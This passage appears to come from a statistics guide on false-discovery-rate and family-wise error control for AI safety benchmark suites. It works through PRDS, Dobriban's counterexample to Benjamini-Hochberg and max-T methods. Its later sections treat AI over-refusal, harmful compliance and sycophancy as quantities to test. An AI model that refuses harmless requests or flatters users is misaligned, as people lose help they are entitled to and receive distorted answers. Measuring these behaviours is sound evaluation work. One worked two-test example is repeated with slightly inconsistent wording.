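Flipping whole clusters can make each category's p-value valid, but the categories may still be related. A judge that is unusually strict for one run affects all 200 categories, and so does a prompt template that appears in every category. Holm's procedure limits the FWER however the tests are related. The proof for Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) assumed that the p-value of each true null hypothesis is independent of all the others, and few suites meet that condition.

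The relevant dependence is between the tests' random errors. If a new model is more willing to help with everything, many null hypotheses are false at once, but this alone doesn't make the p-values dependent. The FDR is an average over the random prompts, answers and grades, with the set of true null hypotheses held fixed.

### Positive dependence

In 2001 Benjamini and Yekutieli extended BH's guarantee to tests that satisfy positive regression dependence on the subset of true nulls (PRDS). The definition needs the idea of an increasing set. This is a set of lists of p-values that, if it contains one list, also contains every list whose entries are all at least as large. "BH rejects at most five hypotheses" describes an increasing set, because raising p-values never adds a rejection. The p-values satisfy PRDS if, for every true null hypothesis k and every increasing set A, the probability

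P((p₁, ..., p_m) ∈ A, given p_k ≤ x)

never falls as x rises. Informally, as Barber and Samworth explain, a higher p-value for a true null hypothesis should not go with lower p-values elsewhere.

Lei (2026) points out in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* that one-sided tests on jointly normal statistics satisfy PRDS if no true null hypothesis has a statistic that is negatively correlated with any other. The tests that share a judge calibration in the section on graders roughly meet this condition, because an error in the calibration moves all 200 statistics in the same direction, so BH still limits the FDR to 5%.

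Under PRDS, BH has the same bound as under independence, FDR ≤ αm₀/m, where m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true. To prove it, let t_r = rα/m be BH's threshold at rank r and R the number of rejections. A true null hypothesis k adds to the FDR

Σ (1/r) × P(p_k ≤ t_r and R = r) ≤ (α/m) × Σ P(R = r, given p_k ≤ t_r),

where both sums run over r from 1 to m. The inequality holds because p_k ≤ t_r has probability at most rα/m. Each term in the second sum equals

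P(R ≤ r, given p_k ≤ t_r) − P(R ≤ r − 1, given p_k ≤ t_r).

The event R ≤ r − 1 is an increasing set, so by PRDS the subtracted probability is at least P(R ≤ r − 1 | p_k ≤ t_(r−1)), which is the first part of the previous term. After substituting this bound, adjacent terms cancel, so the whole sum is at most 1 and hypothesis k adds at most α/m to the FDR. *Two simple sufficient conditions for FDR control* (2008) uses PRDS in a similar way.

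PRDS fails if two tests use the same data to detect opposite changes. Suppose one tests for a decrease in the new model's refusal rate and the other for an increase, so that the second p-value is 1 minus the first. If the first is at most 0.1, the second must be at least 0.9. With no limit on the first, the probability that the second is at least 0.9 is only 10%. PRDS does not allow this probability to fall as the limit on the first p-value rises. Comparisons between neighbours on a leaderboard have a similar problem. If the second-placed model scores low by chance, it looks further behind the first and less far ahead of the third.

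The FDR can stay within its limit even when the tests fail PRDS. In the example with two opposite tests, BH at 5% rejects only if one p-value is at or below 0.025, which happens with probability exactly 5% if both null hypotheses are true.

### The worst case for 200 tests

With no assumption about dependence, the FDR of BH is at most

α × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m) × m₀/m.

For 200 tests the sum in brackets is 5.88, so running BH at 5% guarantees only that the FDR is at most 29%. Barber and Samworth note that this bound can't be improved.

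A case with two tests shows where the sum comes from. BH at 5% has the thresholds 0.025 and 0.05. Suppose both null hypotheses are true, and exactly one of the following happens with probability 2.5% each:

- the first p-value is at or below 0.025 and the second is above 0.05;
- the second is at or below 0.025 and the first is above 0.05;
- both are between 0.025 and 0.05.

In a two-test example where both null hypotheses are true and BH is run at 5%, three cases each have probability 2.5%: the first p-value is just below 0.025 and the second is above 0.05, the reverse, or both are just below 0.05. Otherwise both are above 0.05. Each p-value is valid on its own, but BH rejects something in all three cases, so the FDR is 7.5%, or 5% × (1 + 1/2). With 200 tests, the worst case requires that, for every r from 1 to 200, exactly r p-values land just below BH's threshold at rank r with probability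 0.05/r. It is hard to think of anything in a benchmark suite that would arrange the p-values so precisely.

The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction guards against this case by running BH at α divided by the sum. For 200 tests at 5%, the level is 0.05/5.88 = 0.0085. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) describes the correction as much more conservative than BH. If the tests are independent and the unsafe rate has tripled from 4% to 12% in 20 categories, BH finds about 74% of those categories, Benjamini-Yekutieli just under half, and Bonferroni 43%.

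Holm's procedure is nearly as powerful here and also limits the FDR under any dependence, because the FDR never exceeds the FWER. Its thresholds are higher than Benjamini-Yekutieli's up to rank 6, so Benjamini-Yekutieli is useful only when an analyst expects more than six rejections. With ordinary Monte Carlo p-values, Benjamini-Yekutieli also needs at least 23,512 draws to reject a single hypothesis, compared with 3,999 for Holm or BH.

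### Correlated two-sided tests

Many statisticians believed that BH also controlled the FDR for two-sided tests on correlated normal statistics, a common case that PRDS doesn't cover. If one of two positively correlated statistics is very high, the other tends to be higher too, and if the first is very low, the other tends to be lower. The first statistic's two-sided p-value is small in both cases, so the usual proofs of PRDS fail. The FDR nevertheless consistently stayed within the limit in simulations. Benjamini wrote in a 2010 review that the evidence for control under any correlation was convincing, although a full proof was missing. On the same question, Sarkar wrote in 2023 that the answer was "generally believed to be yes".

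In July 2026 Edgar Dobriban published a counterexample in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*. He had given GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model, the definition of BH and asked it to prove or disprove the conjecture. After about 90 minutes it produced the counterexample, the proof and the code for the numerical part, and he checked them.

The example is a factor model, in which one random number Z influences every test. Z and each test's own noise ε have standard normal distributions.

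| Share of tests | Null hypothesis | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | true | 0.3 Z + 0.954 ε |
| 1% | false | 2.4 − 0.3 Z + 0.954 ε |
| 3% | false | 4.4 − 0.72 Z + 0.694 ε |

The theorem states that BH at the 1% level has an FDR above 1.04% once the number of tests is large enough.

Once Z is known, the tests are independent. With enough of them, BH's cut-off settles at a value t that depends only on Z, and the false share of the rejections is about

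0.01 × 0.96 × F(t)/t,

where F(t) is the share of true null hypotheses with p-values at or below t for that Z. If the cut-off were the same for every Z, F(t)/t would average 1 and the FDR would be 0.96%. But the false null hypotheses also move with Z. When Z is large and positive, their statistics shrink and the cut-off becomes much stricter. The statistics of the true null hypotheses have moved away from zero, which gives them too many small p-values, and this excess is proportionally largest at strict cut-offs. The bounds in the proof imply that when Z is between 2 and 3, on average at least 6.4% of the rejections are false. When Z is between 3 and 4, which is rare, the figure is at least 39%.

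To turn this into a proof, the code divides the range of Z from −5 to 5 into 1,000 intervals. For each interval, it uses arithmetic that tracks every rounding error to compute a lower bound on the false share. The bounds, weighted by the probability of each interval, add up to 0.010417.

### How large the excess is

An FDR of 1.04% instead of 1% would not change any decision about a model. In Dobriban's simulations, the excess was not detectable with 5,000 or 10,000 tests. With 20,000 tests, the estimated FDR was 1.036%, and its 95% interval lay above 1%.

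Lei found larger violations. With enough tests, the FDR of BH at the 5% level can reach at least 6.3% for two-sided tests and 8.1% for one-sided ones. The one-sided figure comes from the formula

α√(ln(1/α)/π) + α/2 + P(Z > √(2 ln(1/α))),

where Z is again standard normal. Divided by α, this grows without limit as α shrinks, so no fixed multiple of α bounds the FDR for all normal statistics.

Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, gives an example with 200 tests. The test statistics for the 199 true null hypotheses have correlations of 0.09 with one another and −0.3 with the statistic for the single false one. At the 5% level, the FDR stays just under its limit, at 4.94% for one-sided tests and 4.97% for two-sided ones. At the 0.5% level, it exceeds the limit by only 1.1% of that level for one-sided tests and 0.3% for two-sided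 ones.

Wei also proves an upper bound on the FDR for normal statistics that doesn't depend on the number of tests. For two-sided tests at the 5% level, this bound is 41%, which is lower than the general bound only when there are more than about 1,900 tests. A sharper result covers models in which a fixed number of common factors create all the dependence. For very small α, the worst-case FDR in these models has the same leading term as in Lei's examples. These models are closer to a safety suite, where a judge and a set of templates may be the main common factors.

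Su (2018) proves an intermediate result in *The FDR-Linking Theorem*, which assumes PRDS only among the true null hypotheses. If at least a share x of BH's rejections are false, the p-values of the true null hypotheses must be small enough for Simes's test to reject at level α/x. Simes's inequality holds under PRDS, so the probability of this is at most α/x. Averaging over x gives

FDR ≤ α × (1 + ln(1/α)),

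which is 20% for α = 0.05, whatever the number of tests.

| Dependence between tests | FDR of BH at the 5% level, 200 tests |
|---|---|
| Independent or PRDS | at most 5% |
| PRDS among the true null hypotheses only | at most 20% |
| Any | at most 29% |

For one-sided tests with a few common factors, a cautious analyst could run BH at 2.9%, where Lei's formula gives a false discovery rate just under 5%. Nobody has proved that this keeps the rate below 5%, but it loses much less power than the Benjamini-Yekutieli level of 0.85%.

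### What links the categories of a safety suite

Every category compares the same two models, but their true unsafe rates are fixed, so sharing the models mainly determines which null hypotheses are false together. The judge can cause errors to occur together across categories. If it tends to read ambiguous answers as compliance during the new model's run, harmful compliance seems to rise in every hazard category. Prompt style can have the same effect. Suppose evaluators fill the same 50 templates with details from each category, and the new model is more willing than the old one to answer requests framed as fiction. If the 50 templates happen to include many fictional framings, the new model looks worse in every category.

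For one-sided tests for an increase in harmful compliance, both effects move the statistics in the same direction, so PRDS is a reasonable assumption. It is an approximation, because counts of unsafe answers are not normal and a template could increase unsafe answers for one hazard while reducing them for another.

Many suites also test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. If the judge classifies ambiguous answers as compliance, over-refusal seems to fall while harmful compliance seems to rise. The two groups of tests are then negatively related, and PRDS fails for the suite as a whole. If the new model has truly become worse on over-refusal but not on harmful compliance, the pattern resembles Lei's one-sided example, where the true null hypotheses are positively correlated with one another and negatively correlated with the false ones. Replacing the pairs of tests with two-sided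 tests of any change in refusals doesn't restore PRDS, because Dobriban's theorem covers two-sided tests.

A simple remedy is to run BH separately on the two groups and divide α in proportion to their sizes. With 160 hazard categories and 40 over-refusal categories, an α of 5% splits into 4% and 1%. The proportion of false rejections in the combined list is never more than the sum of the proportions in the two lists, so the combined FDR is at most 5%, and PRDS has to hold only within each group. The threshold at each rank is also unchanged, since 0.04/160 and 0.01/40 both equal 0.05/200. The only drawback is that rejections in one group no longer relax the cut-off for the other.

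### Published appeals to positive dependence

Researchers who use BH rarely check PRDS. Fischer and colleagues observe that analysts usually cannot check it when they use permutation p-values, and that they assume it holds unless they have evidence against it. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) warns that PRDS also restricts how true null hypotheses relate to false ones, and lists genetics and finance as fields where PRDS is hard to verify.

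Mytsyk and colleagues, who ran 166 one-sided tests in their sycophancy study, call positive dependence the plausible case because tests within a training run share questions and a base model. The argument is partly right. If the base model happened to give in to the user unusually often when they measured it, every comparison with that measurement would look like an improvement. Sharing a base model would not have this effect if they had measured it afresh for each test.

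Some of their tests could also be negatively dependent. Suppose the base model gives the wrong answer when a user presses it. If it happened to answer the same question correctly without pressure, its measured sycophancy and its measured accuracy without pressure both go up. The first increase makes the later reduction in sycophancy look larger, while the second makes any later gain in accuracy look smaller. Positive dependence may well dominate, but they didn't measure it, and without PRDS the general FDR bound for 166 tests is 28% instead of 5%.

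A safety team that has rerun its suite can make a rough check by adding up the unsafe answers over all hazard categories in each run, doing the same for over-refusals, and seeing whether the two totals rise and fall together. A clear negative correlation is a reason to separate the groups. A positive correlation is reassuring but doesn't prove PRDS, which is a condition on all the p-values jointly.

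### Dependence and simulated p-values

The agreement guarantee holds under any dependence between tests, as its proof showed. But it only ensures agreement with the ideal list, so if dependence raises that list's FDR to 8%, the simulation reproduces that rate.

The validity guarantee requires that the draws not add harmful dependence between tests. Fischer and colleagues show that if the ideal p-values satisfy the slightly stronger version of PRDS and each test has its own independent draws, the numbers of exceedances after any fixed numbers of draws satisfy PRDS. BH therefore remains valid with ordinary Monte Carlo p-values. Their proof for BH with anytime-valid p-values also assumes that each test has its own draws.

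Reusing the same coin tosses for all 200 categories breaks this assumption. Suppose the new model did worse on the first prompt of one category and better on the first prompt of another. A toss that reverses both signs lowers one simulated statistic and raises the other, so the shared tosses make the two p-values negatively dependent. Tossing separate coins for each category is safer for BH and takes almost no extra computation.

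Draws from reruns are harder to make independent across categories, because whatever affects a run affects every category in it. Sending the requests in random order, as in the earlier list of checks, also removes much of this dependence. If some dependence remains, Holm's method is still valid as long as each p-value is valid.

### Using joint draws: max-T methods

Some corrections, of which max-T is the simplest, gain power by using the dependence between tests. They need joint draws, in which each simulated data set covers all the tests.

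1. Put the statistics of all the categories on a common scale.
2. Simulate the whole suite under the null hypothesis, either by rerunning it or by flipping signs. When the categories share templates, one coin toss reverses the differences for a template in all 200 categories.
3. Record only the largest of the 200 simulated statistics, and repeat this until there are B such maxima.
4. For each category, count the maxima at or above its observed statistic, add one, and divide by 1 + B. The result is an adjusted p-value, which the analyst compares directly with α.

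The proof that this limits the FWER applies the exchangeability argument for a single Monte Carlo p-value to the largest statistic among the true null hypotheses. The real data set must be exchangeable with the simulated ones for these hypotheses jointly, not just for each category separately. Step-down versions remove the rejected categories, recompute the maxima from the rest and test again.

Max-T gains power from strong positive correlation, because the largest of 200 similar statistics is not much larger than any one of them. For 200 normal statistics with pairwise correlations of 0.5, the p-value threshold for each test rises from Bonferroni's 0.00025 to about 0.0007, and the chance of detecting a tripled unsafe rate rises from 43% to about 54%. With correlations of 0.1, the gain is negligible.

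The bigger advantage for a safety suite is that max-T needs far fewer draws. Its p-values are already adjusted for all 200 tests, so 19 reruns, which cost $950, are enough to reject at the 5% level. With 19 runs, a category's adjusted p-value reaches 1/20 only if its statistic exceeds all 3,800 simulated ones. BH with pooled draws rejects the same categories, but the guarantee in the earlier section was only an FDR of 9.7% under independence. By the max-T argument, the FWER is at most 5% under any dependence between categories, if whole runs are interchangeable. Another 19 runs could easily give different rejections, so 99 runs, which cost $4,950, are a better choice. A category can then be rejected even if up to four of the 99 maxima reach its statistic.

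### A comparison of corrections

Arawjo compared eleven ways of handling multiple tests, including no correction, in simulated AI evaluations. In each simulation, 3 to 20 models answered the same set of 15 to 1,000 questions, and the tests compared every pair of models. Power here means the probability of showing that the best model differs from each of the others. The table gives averages at the 5% level.

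| Correction | FWER, pass/fail | Power, pass/fail | FWER, continuous | Power, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 3.1% | 41.6% |
| Max-T | 3.5% | 21.9% | 4.0% | 40.4% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Westfall-Young | 4.6% | 22.9% | 4.9% | 41.6% |
| BH | 2.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% | 45.5% |

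Romano-Wolf is a step-down version of max-T, and Westfall-Young is a related method based on permutations. BH has the most power, but its low FWER in the table is misleading, because Arawjo measured it with all the models equally good. BH no longer limits the FWER once some models are better than others.

Among the methods that aim to limit the FWER, using the dependence between tests added very little power. Romano-Wolf's power is only about one percentage point higher than Holm's, and Shaffer's procedure does as well as Romano-Wolf without joint draws. Shaffer's procedure uses the logical relations between the hypotheses. With three models, if A and B differ, C can't be equal to both, so at most one of the two remaining null hypotheses is true and the next threshold can be α instead of α/2.

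Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for 30 or more questions and Shaffer's procedure for fewer. For pass/fail data, Arawjo also recommends Shaffer's procedure if any model has fewer than five passes or fewer than five failures, because Romano-Wolf can then make too many false rejections. On real benchmark results with only ten questions, Romano-Wolf's FWER was 7.8%.

A suite of hazard categories often falls under that exception, since a model with an unsafe rate of 2% gives about five unsafe answers in 250. Shaffer's procedure is the same as Holm's there, because a regression in one hazard category doesn't logically rule out anything in another. For a suite with rare failures and recorded grades, Holm with a separate simulation or exact calculation for each category is therefore the safer way to limit the FWER. The stronger assumption behind max-T is justified mainly when the draws are reruns and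 the budget covers only a few dozen of them.
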